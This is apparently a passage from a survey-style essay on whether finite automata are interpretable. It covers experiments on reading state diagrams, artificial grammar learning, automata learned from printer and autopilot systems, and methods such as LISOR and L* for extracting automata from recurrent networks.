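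Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states*, made this comparison in five experiments with students and professionals, using diagrams of 10 to 25 states. Some of the questions were almost pure forward simulation. In the last experiment, professionals were given a diagram of a digital watch with four buttons and had to say what would happen if someone pressed the first button twice, then the second, and then repeated the whole sequence. They also had to find the shortest series of presses that would change the watch from midnight on 1 January 2000 to 3:07 on 13 June 2005, which requires working out which inputs produce a given result, as in counterfactual simulation.

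None of the five experiments settled on its own whether grouping the states helped. After combining the results, Cruz-Lemus and colleagues doubted that grouping made diagrams easier to understand or remember, although it did seem to help people acquire knowledge from them. In an earlier experiment, they had shown 38 students the same system with no grouping, one level of grouping or two, and the students understood the version without grouping best.

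Ali, Yue and Briand (2011), in *Does Aspect-Oriented Modeling Help Improve the Readability of UML State Machines?*, got a more favourable result for hierarchy. They mainly studied a third notation, which puts additions such as an emergency stop in a separate diagram, and included flat and hierarchical diagrams for comparison. They trained graduate students in all three notations, then asked each student ten questions about one kind of diagram, such as what happens when a certain event occurs in a certain state. The first experiment, in Pakistan, used diagrams of a lift with two emergency functions. The second, in Beijing, used the lift again and then a videoconferencing system with three additional functions.

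| Experiment | Arrows in the flat diagrams | Arrows in the hierarchical diagrams | Flat score out of 10 | Hierarchical score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, lift | 27 and 27 | 18 and 15 | 4.50 | 8.56 |
| Beijing, lift | 27 and 23 | 21 and 17 | 5.33 | 7.06 |
| Beijing, video system | 17, 15 and 11 | 19, 20 and 14 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The differences were statistically significant for the lift but not for the video system. The groups were small. In Pakistan, eight students used the flat diagrams and nine used the hierarchical ones. The hierarchical group there spent about five minutes longer on the questions, which may explain some of its lead. In Beijing, where every group had half an hour, the lead on the lift was smaller but still clear.

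The results may have varied because of the number of arrows. For the lift, grouping states removed many arrows, and students understood the hierarchical diagrams better. For the video system, the hierarchical diagrams had more arrows than the flat ones, and the advantage almost disappeared. The number of states explains the results less well, because the hierarchical lift diagrams in Beijing had slightly more states than the flat ones and still produced better scores. Three comparisons can't establish the cause, particularly since the two systems also differed in other ways. But fewer arrows would plausibly help, because a reader has to follow them to find out what happens next.

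Ali and colleagues also tested whether students could find mistakes, by removing arrows that the written specification required. For the emergency stop in the Beijing lift experiment, they removed ten arrows from the flat diagram and the one corresponding arrow from the hierarchical diagram. With the flat diagram, 73% of students found at least one missing arrow but only about 6% found all ten, while 46% found the missing arrow in the hierarchical diagram. So when a mistake is repeated in many places, readers are more likely to notice it somewhere but rarely find every instance. Someone checking a safety system needs to find them all, because the lift would not make an emergency stop in any state whose arrow was still missing.

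These scores qualify Hou and Zhou's claim that people can easily simulate a simple automaton from its graph. The diagrams had 5 to 17 states with helpful names, and the students had studied the notation, yet those using flat diagrams scored only 4.5 to 6.4 out of 10. The questions were often harder than following one string, because some required listing every relevant transition. Still, people can't always read a diagram accurately, even when it fits on a page.

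State diagrams may also be more useful for some systems than for others. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues describe two experiments by Otero and Dolado, who compared three kinds of UML diagram. State diagrams worked best for real-time systems that react to events. For business information systems, people did better with sequence diagrams, which show, in order, the messages that pass between parts of a program.

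### Replacing code with a state machine

A state machine can also help people understand a system that already exists as code. Much of the software in cars and other devices is written in C, and an engineer may find it hard to see its overall behaviour by reading the code line by line. *Transformation- and Pattern-based State Machine Mining* (2020) cites Said, Quante and Koschke's *Do extracted state machine models help to understand embedded software?* (2019) as having shown that state machine models extracted from C code help people understand it.

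This is encouraging for automata, but extraction from code has an advantage over extraction from a network. A program that extracts every possible state from code tends to produce a machine too detailed to read. An engineer can fix this by keeping only the variables that matter, because the programmer gave the variables names and purposes. The ten numbers in a layer of a gated network's hidden state have no names to guide such a choice.

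Another comparison with code suggests that state-based models may mainly save time. *On the Impact of State-based Model-Driven Development* (2018) reports five experiments in which 100 students changed software using either state-based models or Java code. They finished faster with the models, but their changes were correct no more often.

### Learning an automaton from its strings

People can learn to predict an automaton without being given a description of it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s under the name *artificial grammar learning*. The grammar is a small automaton, usually with about six states, that generates strings of letters. To produce a string, the experimenter follows the arrows from the start to an accepting state and writes down the letter on each arrow.

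Arthur Reber introduced the method in *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967). He told people they were doing a memory task and had them memorise strings of the letters P, S, T, V and X. He then told them that the strings followed rules, but not what the rules were, and asked them to classify new strings, half of which followed the rules. They classified about 79% correctly, when guessing would have given 50%, but could say very little about the rules. Many later experiments found the same pattern, though accuracy was more often between 60% and 70%.

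The participants could predict the automaton's behaviour without being able to simulate it. They never saw the states or the transition table, so they couldn't have carried out even one step of its run. The clerk, by contrast, can run his automaton but doesn't know its rule. The participants would have learned just as much from a neural network that generated the same strings, so their success isn't evidence that automata are more interpretable.

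### The dispute over what people learn

Reber believed people had unconsciously learned the abstract structure of the grammar. In a 1969 experiment, he changed the letters halfway through the memory task but kept the automaton, and people went on memorising new strings about as easily as before. When he changed the automaton and kept the letters, they did worse. This suggests they had learned something more general than particular letters.

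Other psychologists proposed simpler explanations. Lee Brooks argued in 1978 that people remember whole strings and accept new ones that look similar. This might also explain how they cope with new letters, because a string such as TPPPS resembles XVVVT in having three identical letters in the middle. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990), Perruchet and Pacteau argued that people mostly learn which letters can follow which. They gave one group complete strings to study and another only the letter pairs in those strings. The second group classified new strings almost as well as the first. People were also better at rejecting strings with a forbidden pair than strings with permitted pairs in the wrong places, as we would expect if they knew the pairs but not the automaton.

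How well someone can predict an automaton from such fragments depends on the automaton. For the three-zeros automaton, a person who notices that 000 never appears in the accepted strings knows the entire rule. Knowing only the permitted pairs wouldn't help, since 00 is allowed. For the automaton that accepts strings of a's and b's with an odd number of a's, longer fragments don't help either, because any short sequence can appear in both accepted and rejected strings. This automaton has only two states, fewer than the three-zeros automaton, but a person would have to think of counting the a's to predict it.

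Psychologists also disagree about whether the knowledge is unconscious. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or unacceptable. The marks amounted to rough personal rules that were accurate enough to account for how well people classified the strings. Reber and his colleagues replied that participants might have been guessing at reasons because the task required them to mark something.

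Mathews and colleagues (1989) tested how much of this knowledge people could pass on. Participants stopped from time to time to explain to an unseen partner how to choose the right strings. The partners, who had only these instructions, did better than chance but worse than the participants who gave them, so participants could apparently describe some of what they knew but not all. Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992) found that patients with amnesia classified strings about as well as other people, although they were much worse at recognising the strings they had studied. Classification therefore probably does not depend entirely on consciously remembering whole strings.

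None of these findings shows that people reconstruct the automaton's states. Most of their success could come from remembering fragments and comparing new strings with earlier ones, a method that will agree with the automaton on many strings but fail on others. Someone who predicts this way can't reliably say why the automaton rejected a particular string, and may not know when to distrust a prediction.

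### Complexity and the value of a diagram

Artificial grammars provide another way to measure an automaton's complexity. In *Does Complexity Matter?*, Schiff and Katan (2014) compared 56 experiments that used ten grammars and measured each grammar's *topological entropy*, which reflects how quickly the number of strings grows as the strings get longer. The three-zeros automaton accepts 24 strings of length five and 44 of length six. For long strings, each additional symbol multiplies the number by about 1.84, so the entropy is the natural logarithm of 1.84, about 0.61. An automaton that accepts every binary string has only one state, but its entropy is higher, at 0.69.

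People classified strings less accurately when the grammar had higher entropy. This fits Chapman and colleagues' suggestion that an automaton can be easier to understand if it allows fewer strings. Entropy reflects how much freedom the automaton leaves at each step, which the number of states does not. But it isn't a complete measure of difficulty either, since the one-state automaton that accepts every string would be trivial to predict despite its high entropy.

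Reber, Kassin and colleagues (1980) combined the two kinds of experiment by showing people both a diagram of the grammar and strings it had generated. They explained how the diagram produced strings, either before participants studied the examples, partway through or afterwards. The earlier people saw the diagram, the better they later classified new strings. The diagram seems to have helped most by showing people what to look for in the examples.

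## Reports from engineers and pilots who work with finite-state systems

Engineers and scientists learn automata from data to find out how a printer, a cell or a driver behaves, and airline pilots rely on autopilots that switch between a limited number of modes. These people know their subjects well, and their automata are often larger than the ones in the experiments above. Their reports can show that someone has used an automaton to discover something, or that experts have misjudged one, but not how often either happens, because researchers tend to publish successes and investigators look into failures. The reports also don't compare an automaton with a neural network doing the same job.

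### What people use an automaton for

Hammerschmidt and colleagues noted that people often regard automata as interpretable, and suggested four reasons. People can draw an automaton as a graph. Its computation is transparent, since every symbol leads to the same kind of step and a person can check each step by hand. It is generative, so anyone who follows its arrows to an accepting state produces a string it accepts. The theory of automata is well developed, so engineers who already design systems with them can apply what they know to a new one.

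Some of this is also true of recurrent networks, which repeat the same calculation at every step and can generate strings if trained to predict the next symbol. The automaton's advantage has to come from its diagram, the theory and how easy each step is to check.

Most of Hammerschmidt and colleagues' cases start with a program that learns an automaton from recorded sequences. The program first builds a tree with one path for each sequence, and sequences that begin the same way share the start of their paths. It then merges pairs of states that tend to have similar continuations. Some merges create loops, so the finished automaton also covers sequences that nobody recorded.

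One automaton came from records of people driving behind another car, with symbols for the distance to that car and the difference in speed. It contains a loop through states 1, 6, 11 and 16. The numbers mean nothing to a reader, but the symbols on the arrows show the driver staying close to the car ahead while going slower than it, then at the same speed, then faster, then at the same speed again. Anyone who drives can recognise this as keeping a short gap. Other loops correspond to following at medium and long distances, and the states between the loops show how drivers change from one distance to another.

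Schmidt and Kramer used measurements of gene activity in yeast to learn a timed automaton, in which transitions also depend on how much time has passed. Its graph matched the known yeast cell cycle. That is a good reason to trust the method, but the biologists already knew what to look for.

The wind automaton predicts short-term changes in wind speed. Each arrow is labeled with a range of wind speeds, and each state gives a predicted change. The top state predicts no change, and the states below it cover the exceptions. An expert who doubts a prediction can trace the path to it and see which wind speeds were responsible. Hammerschmidt and colleagues suggest choosing the ranges to match a turbine's thresholds, such as the wind speed at which it starts, so that the states would relate to its physical limits.

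Hammerschmidt and colleagues conclude that interpretation depends on what the user needs and intends, and is not inherent in a model. The biologists wanted to compare a whole cycle with an existing account, whereas a wind forecaster may only want to check one surprising prediction. An automaton could be good for one purpose and useless for the other, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that automata are interpretable by definition. But Hammerschmidt and colleagues didn't test any readers, and the driving and wind cases were their own work, so we don't know how well other people would read the same graphs.

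### A printer controller with 3,410 states

Another of their cases, the Engine Status Manager, is far too large for anyone to understand as a whole. The manufacturer Océ used this software in its printers and copiers to switch them between conditions such as sleep, standby and running. Smeenk (2012) describes it in *Applying Automata Learning to Complex Industrial Software* as stable and well documented after ten years of use. Its developers had specified it as a state diagram with 70 basic states, grouped inside larger ones.

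Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, learned an automaton of this software by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. The automaton is a Mealy machine, which produces an output at every transition instead of accepting or rejecting at the end. The learning program builds a hypothesis from the recorded outputs, then searches for a sequence of inputs on which the hypothesis and the software differ. If it finds one, it revises the hypothesis and searches again.

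Smeenk's thesis has a small example with two inputs, A and B. The first hypothesis has a single state, and it fails on B, B, A because the real machine gives a different output for an A after two B's. The program adds states to track the B's and ends up with three.

For the printer software, the process took about 60 million queries and produced a machine with 3,410 states and 77 inputs, so its table has 262,570 entries. The learned machine probably has so many more states than the developers' diagram because its states also have to keep track of variables, which the code behind the diagram's arrows handles.

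Hammerschmidt and colleagues reproduce a drawing of this machine with a dot for every state. Near the bottom, thin strands of states stick out from the rest. Someone who knows the controller's design can recognise them as deadlocks, where the software gets stuck. Hammerschmidt and colleagues report that deadlocks are hard to find in the raw data, and that inspecting the drawing helped identify bugs the developers hadn't known about.

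A drawing can be useful even when the automaton is much too large to simulate as a whole. People found the deadlocks by noticing an odd shape and using their knowledge of the design to interpret it, not by following the machine's steps. The drawing would hardly help someone predict what the printer will do after twenty particular inputs, so what the engineers gained from it was neither simulatability nor predictability.

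Smeenk and colleagues also couldn't tell by looking whether the learned machine was correct. Smeenk had failed to learn a correct model in 2012, and in the later attempt, existing test methods couldn't find the remaining errors in some candidate models. They adapted a method that chooses inputs so that the outputs reveal which state the machine is in, and could then verify a state with about three test queries on average. They also built a second model directly from the software's code and showed that the two were equivalent.

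Smeenk had also hoped to find structure in the learned model but ran out of time, so its 3,410 states lack the names and groups that make the developers' own diagram readable. Automata extracted from C code can be just as hard to read. In *Towards Interactive Mining of Understandable State Machine Models from Embedded Software*, Said, Quante and Koschke (2018) therefore let users add constraints to simplify the result, partly because different users are interested in different aspects of the code.

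### Answering questions about a machine nobody can read

An engineer can learn a lot about an automaton of this size by checking specific properties with a *model checker*. This program takes a finite-state model and a precisely stated property, and searches all the states the model can reach for a violation. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that leads to the violation.

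A checker can test whether the three-zeros automaton has the property "whatever the automaton has read so far, some continuation will make it accept". It starts from the accepting states, A, B and C, and works backwards along the arrows, marking every state from which an accepting state is reachable. It never marks D, the trap state, so the property is false, and the string 000 is a counterexample.

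The same method could find every state from which the printer controller can't return to standby. The checker would read each of the 262,570 table entries about once, which takes a computer very little time. A clerk would need about 729 hours at ten seconds an entry.

Engineers usually write such properties in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. A property might require that every request for standby is eventually followed by standby or an error message. Hammerschmidt and colleagues list this kind of checking as a benefit of an automaton being generative. They cite Smetsers and colleagues, who ran programs on automatically generated inputs, learned automata from the results, and checked properties of the automata.

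Model checking helps a person understand a large machine because its answer is usually small. A counterexample may be only a few steps long, so an engineer can trace it by hand even if the machine's full table is unreadable. This requires step-by-step simulatability but not simulatability of the whole model.

However, the engineer has to think of the right questions. A controller might pass every check and still do something bad that nobody thought to rule out. If the automaton was learned from a system, the answers may also be wrong wherever the automaton differs from the system.

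Engineers sometimes don't need to read an automaton to use it. *Refactoring of legacy software using model learning and equivalence checking* describes a company replacing an old control component with a new implementation. The engineers learned an automaton from each version and compared the two with a model checker, which helped them improve the new implementation. An exact comparison of this kind can be intractable for recurrent networks, so the engineers had a practical reason to want automata, but it had little to do with whether a person could simulate them.

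### Pilots who mispredict an autopilot

An autopilot mode is a setting in which the autopilot does one job, such as holding an altitude or climbing at a fixed rate. The modes have names and definite rules for switching between them, like the states of a small automaton. Javaux (2005), in *Conception des pilotes automatiques et Facteurs Humains*, counts about 20 modes on the Boeing 737, 42 on the Airbus A340 and 44 on the A380. Pilots select some modes, but the autopilot also changes modes automatically.

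Degani and Heymann report in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* that logical statements make up more than 80% of the code in modern flight control systems, and they consider state diagrams a natural way to describe them. An autopilot isn't strictly a finite automaton, though, because many of its transitions depend on speed or altitude, which vary continuously.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well airline pilots understood the automation of the Boeing 737-300. Twenty volunteers each flew a simulated one-hour flight. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on it. During the flight, Sarter and Woods gave the pilots tasks, asked them what the automation would do next, and introduced failures.

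No more than five pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on questions about less common situations.

| Task | Pilots who answered correctly, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Say how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 |
| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
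| Name all three ways of leaving the approach mode once it is guiding the descent | 3 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in a "path" descent | 9 |
| Explain how it controls speed in a "speed" descent | 8 |

The aborted takeoff shows how pilots can get a rule wrong. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again, so the pilot has to disconnect the automatic throttle. Above 64 knots, pulling the levers back is enough. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnect step, and only three of them realised the mistake when asked directly. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting was just standard procedure.

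A pilot might need to leave the approach mode urgently if air traffic control ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots did not know any way to do it. Six thought that pressing the approach button again would work, but it doesn't.

Experience made a major difference on only three tasks. Sarter and Woods compared these results with earlier surveys and suspected that pilots overestimated how well they understood the system. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

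Most of these questions required a kind of forward simulation. The results show that a system with a modest number of named states and fixed rules can be hard to predict, even for people trained to use it. They don't contradict Hou and Zhou's claim that a person can follow an automaton with its table or diagram in view, because the pilots had no transition table to consult.

The error rates are probably higher than in normal flight, because Sarter and Woods designed the scenario around known difficulties. Still, the problem extended beyond this group of pilots. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a 2004 report by Boeing researchers, who found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode always takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan.

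### Which rules people forget

To explain these errors, Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, wrote out the transition rules for four modes of the same family of aircraft. He found 44 rules and estimated that the complete set would exceed 100 or even 200. The operations manual was incomplete and sometimes wrong, so memorizing it would not have taught a pilot all the rules. Javaux also had to consult a maintenance manual, interview instructors and run simulator sessions.

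Javaux first tried to measure how difficult each rule was by the average number of conditions a pilot has to check. Suppose a transition requires three conditions, each as likely to be true as false. The pilot always checks one of them, needs to check another half of the time, and has to check the last a quarter of the time, so the average is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} = 1.75.$$

The measure gave high scores to rules for changing modes during an approach, where Sarter and Woods had seen many errors. But Javaux concluded that the measure couldn't predict which mistakes pilots would make, because it didn't account for their experience with each rule or the similarities between rules.

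He proposed instead that pilots forget conditions that are nearly always true. Pressing the altitude-hold button normally makes the aircraft level off, but it has no effect when the autopilot is following the radio signal that guides the descent to a runway. Pilots rarely want to level off at that point, so some remember only that the button works. When they do want to level off there, they press it repeatedly.

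Pilots also extend a common rule to cases where it doesn't apply. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels the aircraft off as it nears the target altitude. After an abandoned landing with two autopilots engaged, it does so only if the target was at least 1,000 feet above the aircraft at the start of the climb and the tail's trim setting is suitable. These conditions usually hold, so pilots may never learn about them. If either fails, the aircraft will climb through its target.

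Javaux reports that these ideas, together with two others about planning and cockpit design, accounted for most or all of the difficulties known from instructors and earlier research. He also used them to predict some problems that instructors hadn't reported but then confirmed. He called the results preliminary and had yet to test the predictions in experiments with pilots. In the subtitle of a later paper, *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (2002), Javaux attributes users' knowledge of such systems to implicit learning, the process that Reber studied with artificial grammars. Pilots do seem to resemble Reber's participants in that they can predict familiar sequences without knowing all the rules.

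### Comparing a pilot's mental model with the machine

A pilot doesn't need to know every transition. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) treats the user's mental model as a second, usually simpler, state machine and asks whether it is good enough for a given task. In one example, a machine can go from state 1 to state 5 through either state 2 or state 3, depending on a condition. A user who only has to reach state 5 can ignore the condition, but one who has to avoid state 2 needs to know the condition and be able to see whether it holds.

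Degani and Heymann apply this to a real autopilot. Suppose an aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet, and at 7,000 feet the autopilot switches to its "capture" mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the pilot to go back down. If the pilot sets the altitude to 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to it, but if the pilot sets it to 6,000 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude limit.

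Both new altitudes are below the aircraft, but only 6,000 feet is below the point where capture began. In the pilot's mental model, setting a lower altitude during capture always has the same result, but in the machine it can have either of two. According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor the pilots' training covered this difference.

They quote an incident report from a crew who ran into this behaviour. The aircraft had passed 26,500 feet on its way to 27,000 when controllers told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude, by which time they were at 28,500 feet.

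Training alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a pilot who knew the rule would also need to know the altitude at which capture began, which varies from one climb to another. The cockpit display doesn't record that altitude, so the pilot would have to read it at the exact moment the mode changed. Even with a perfect transition table, a person can't simulate a machine without knowing the conditions that determine its next state. Degani and Heymann recommend changing the display, for instance by showing whether the aircraft will capture the new altitude.

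A computer can search for mismatches like this before they surprise anyone. *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the system and the operator's mental model as finite-state systems, then uses a model checker to find sequences of events after which the two differ. Designers can then change the system, the training or the procedures. The results depend on how well the mental model that researchers write down matches the operator's, though, and pilots who have forgotten different rules will have different mental models.

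## Automata extracted from gated networks: size, accuracy and agreement

Hou and Zhou *extracted* their automata, meaning they built each one to imitate a trained network. The automaton can serve as a readable substitute only if it is small and nearly always gives the network's answer. Its *fidelity* is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network, and its accuracy is the share on which it is correct. An automaton that matched the network on every input, including the network's mistakes, would have perfect fidelity but would be no more accurate than the network.

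### How LISOR builds an automaton

Hou and Zhou's method, LISOR, relies on the tendency of hidden states to form clusters. If two strings leave a network with nearly the same hidden state, the network will usually respond the same way to whatever follows, so one state of an automaton could represent both. When Hou and Zhou plotted 400 hidden states from each of their gated networks, they saw about 11 clusters for the MGU and 9 each for the GRU and the LSTM.

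The method has six steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Run it on a separate set of strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
3. Sort the recorded vectors into a chosen number of clusters with k-means++. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
4. Treat each cluster as a state, and add a start state for the moment before the first symbol.
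5. For each state and symbol, count which clusters the network moved to next, and keep only the most frequent destination.
6. Give each cluster's centre to the network's own classifier. If the classifier answers yes, the state is accepting.

Suppose the network reads a 0 in cluster 5 a hundred times, moving to cluster 2 sixty times and to cluster 7 forty times. LISOR records only the move to cluster 2, so in the other forty cases the automaton's state differs from the network's after that symbol and may never match it again. Hou and Zhou discard the rarer moves to keep the automaton deterministic, and they say this is why their automata are less accurate than the networks.

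One version of the method, LISOR-k, clusters the hidden states alone, and the other, LISOR-x, adds position features. For $n$ recorded strings, LISOR-x appends $n$ numbers to each hidden state. At the $j$-th symbol of string $i$, the $i$-th of these numbers is $j$ and the rest are zero. Neighbouring symbols in one string are therefore 1 apart in these extra numbers, while the tenth symbols of two different strings are about 14 apart. Two hidden states with ten components between −1 and 1 are at most about 6.3 apart, so the position features soon outweigh them. This is an odd choice for building an automaton, because a state is supposed to group different strings that should be treated the same way.

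Both versions may also miss some of the network's memory. Hou and Zhou describe the recorded vectors as having ten components, but their networks have three layers of ten units each, so they seem to have clustered only one layer. If so, two network states could fall in the same cluster but differ in the other layers and lead to different answers later.

### Two artificial tasks

In the first task, every string has four symbols, and the network must accept only 0110. The second is the three-zeros task, with strings of 5 to 20 symbols. Hou and Zhou trained each kind of network five times and increased the number of clusters until the automaton reached a target accuracy. The target was 100% for the first task and 70% for the second, because neither the networks nor the automata reached 100% on the second. The table gives the average number of clusters for LISOR-k.

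| Network | Gates | Clusters for 100% on 0110 | Clusters for 70% on three zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0 | 11 | 72.2 |
| MGU | 1 | 6 | 13.6 |
| GRU | 2 | 11.2 | 159.4 |
| LSTM | 3 | 14.6 | 31.8 |

The MGU's automaton for 0110 has seven states, six from clusters plus a start state. This is close to the minimum, since an automaton that accepts only 0110 needs six states, five to track progress through the word and one trap state. But the task is very easy, because always answering "no" is correct for 15 of the 16 possible four-symbol strings. Hou and Zhou also used all 16 strings to build the automata, so the test contained nothing new.

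The results on the three-zeros task are much less impressive, since four states are enough to do it perfectly. The GRU's average is also too low, because three of its five automata never reached 70% with up to 200 clusters, and Hou and Zhou counted each as 201.

An automaton can also reach the 70% target without having found the rule. If all lengths from 5 to 20 are equally likely, and so are both symbols, about 57% of the strings contain three zeros in a row, so always answering "reject" scores 57%. Accepting strings of up to nine symbols and rejecting longer ones scores about 66%. Some automata for the wrong rule score higher still. One that rejects any string with two zeros in a row has three states and scores about 70%, and one that rejects only strings with four in a row has five states and scores about 73%.

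In LISOR's favour, a person may need to read fewer states than there are clusters. In Hou and Zhou's drawing of a 13-cluster automaton from an LSTM, four states are disconnected from the rest because LISOR discarded the transitions that led to them. A standard minimisation algorithm would remove such states and merge states that always lead to the same answers. LISOR doesn't include this step, so some of its automata may be equivalent to much smaller ones.

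### Film reviews

For a practical test, Hou and Zhou trained networks on 2,000 film reviews to tell favourable from unfavourable, then built automata from 200 more. They tried between 2 and 20 clusters and found that fewer worked better, so they reported results for two. In the LISOR-x results below, the first three columns of scores are for single models and the last is for a majority vote of five automata.

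| Network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy of five automata voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 64.7% | 59.2% | 71.9% | 61.5% |
| MGU | 81.8% | 74.0% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| GRU | 81.1% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| LSTM | 72.0% | 66.9% | 75.3% | 75.5% |

Even an automaton with only two states and a start state has a transition table with thousands of columns, because its alphabet is the vocabulary of the reviews. To make it drawable, Hou and Zhou put all the words that cause the same transition on one arrow. In two of the MGU's automata, the words that lead from the other state to the accepting state include "wonderful" and "spectacular", but also "wicked" and "corruption". In two others, the words that lead to the rejecting state include "dullest" and "confusing", but also "merry".

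In a two-state automaton, a word can do only four things: leave the state as it is, make it favourable, make it unfavourable, or switch it to the other one. A word that always makes the state favourable, or always makes it unfavourable, cancels the effect of everything earlier in the review. The verdict therefore depends on the last such word and on how many switches follow it. If "boring" always makes the state unfavourable, the automaton will classify a long, enthusiastic review that ends by calling some other film boring as unfavourable, unless a later word changes the state. Surprisingly, this crude automaton still gets 74% of reviews right.

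The MGU's automaton disagrees with its network on about 44 of the 200 reviews. Because both are right more often than not, they would agree on about 65% of the reviews even if they made their mistakes independently. The fidelity of 77.8% is clearly better than that, but the automaton is still far from reproducing the network.

The automata would probably perform worse on new reviews, because Hou and Zhou built them from the same 200 reviews they used for testing. They did this so that the table would cover every word in the test. The method doesn't use the correct answers, but it copies the network's transitions on those reviews. If a word occurs only once, its entry records what the network did there. A new review will contain words that have no entry.

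Five automata voting together scored 85.0%, compared with 81.8% for the MGU. With 200 reviews, a gap this size could easily be chance. The natural comparison would be with five networks voting, which Hou and Zhou don't report. The voting group is also harder to read than a single automaton, because a person has to run all five at once. An equivalent single automaton could need 33 states, one for the start and one for each combination of the five automata's states.

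### Trust and the number of gates

Hou and Zhou conclude that the automaton is "more trustable" than its network and might replace it where lives are at stake. Their main evidence is that the automata agree with the networks more often than with the correct answers. But we would expect this of any imitation, so it gives no reason to trust one over the original. Replacing the MGU with one of its automata would raise the error rate on film reviews from about 18% to 26%.

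A better argument is that a person can inspect the automaton and correct it, for instance after noticing that it treats "wicked" as praise. That could be an advantage in a safety-critical system, but Hou and Zhou didn't ask anyone to inspect an automaton, simulate one or predict its answers.

They also conclude that a recurrent network needs gates, but that fewer are better. The MGU, which has one gate, did need the fewest clusters on both tasks. But the GRU needed about five times as many clusters as the LSTM on the three-zeros task, even though it has fewer gates. Five runs of each network on two small tasks are not enough to establish a rule about gates.

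The number of clusters also depends on both how well the network learned the task and how neatly it arranges its hidden states, so it doesn't measure either alone. A network that learned the task badly will produce an inaccurate automaton however neat its states are. The LSTM may have had a further handicap, since it keeps part of its memory in a separate cell state, and Hou and Zhou don't appear to have recorded that state.

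### Learning the automaton by asking the network

A different approach is to query the network, much as Smeenk and colleagues did with the printer software. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from a teacher who can answer two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the teacher accepts a given string, and the network can answer this directly. The network can't answer an equivalence query, which asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, for a string that shows the mistake.

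Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries approximately, by building a second, rougher automaton from the network's hidden states. It starts with a single state that covers every hidden state. They compare it with the automaton that L\* proposes, and if the two disagree about a string, they run the string through the network to see which is wrong. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the rougher automaton is wrong, they split one of its states in two. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

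LISOR fixes the number of clusters in advance, but this method adds a state only when a particular string shows it is necessary. L\* always proposes a minimal automaton, so a large result means the network's behaviour is complicated. The method can still stop too early, because the two automata may agree with each other while both differ from the network.

Weiss and colleagues tested the extraction method on the *Tomita languages*, a common benchmark of seven simple rules for strings of two symbols. The fourth is the three-zeros rule. They trained a GRU with two layers of 100 units for each rule and extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. Hou and Zhou's GRU result therefore looks like a problem with their particular networks or with LISOR, not with GRUs in general.

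They also trained GRUs on randomly generated automata with ten states and three symbols. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On average, the automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. In 36 of a larger set of 54 experiments, which included LSTMs, the extracted automaton was exactly the one the network had been trained to imitate.

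The method worked poorly on an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly, but within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which isn't an email address, and more such mistakes followed. After about three minutes, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states that did barely better than chance on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. They also tried k-means with up to 100 clusters, which produced an automaton that rejected everything.

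If a network has learned a simple rule exactly, a small automaton can be both readable and perfectly faithful to it. If the network has learned something messier, we have to choose between small size and fidelity. A small automaton for the intended email rule would match the network on all 42,000 examples, but it wouldn't show that the network accepts "25.net". An automaton that included all such mistakes might be too large to read, and it would also be less accurate than the small one. Zhou described this conflict between fidelity and accuracy in 2004. Hou and Zhou say that it doesn't affect LISOR, because their automata are always less accurate than the networks.

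Dividing up the hidden states more finely doesn't solve the problem either. Weiss and colleagues tried an older method that cuts the range of every hidden unit in half, which gives $2^{50}$ possible states for even their smallest GRU. After 1,000 seconds, it had often produced over 60,000 states without finishing. The automata usually agreed with the network on more than 99% of the strings they covered, but they covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

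### Merging states, and the effect of longer training

Merrill and Tsilivis adapt state merging, the method behind most of Hammerschmidt and colleagues' cases, to networks. They run the network on a few hundred strings and build a tree from those strings. They then merge two states of the tree if the network gives the same answer for both and its hidden states for them point in nearly the same direction. Finally, they minimise the resulting automaton.

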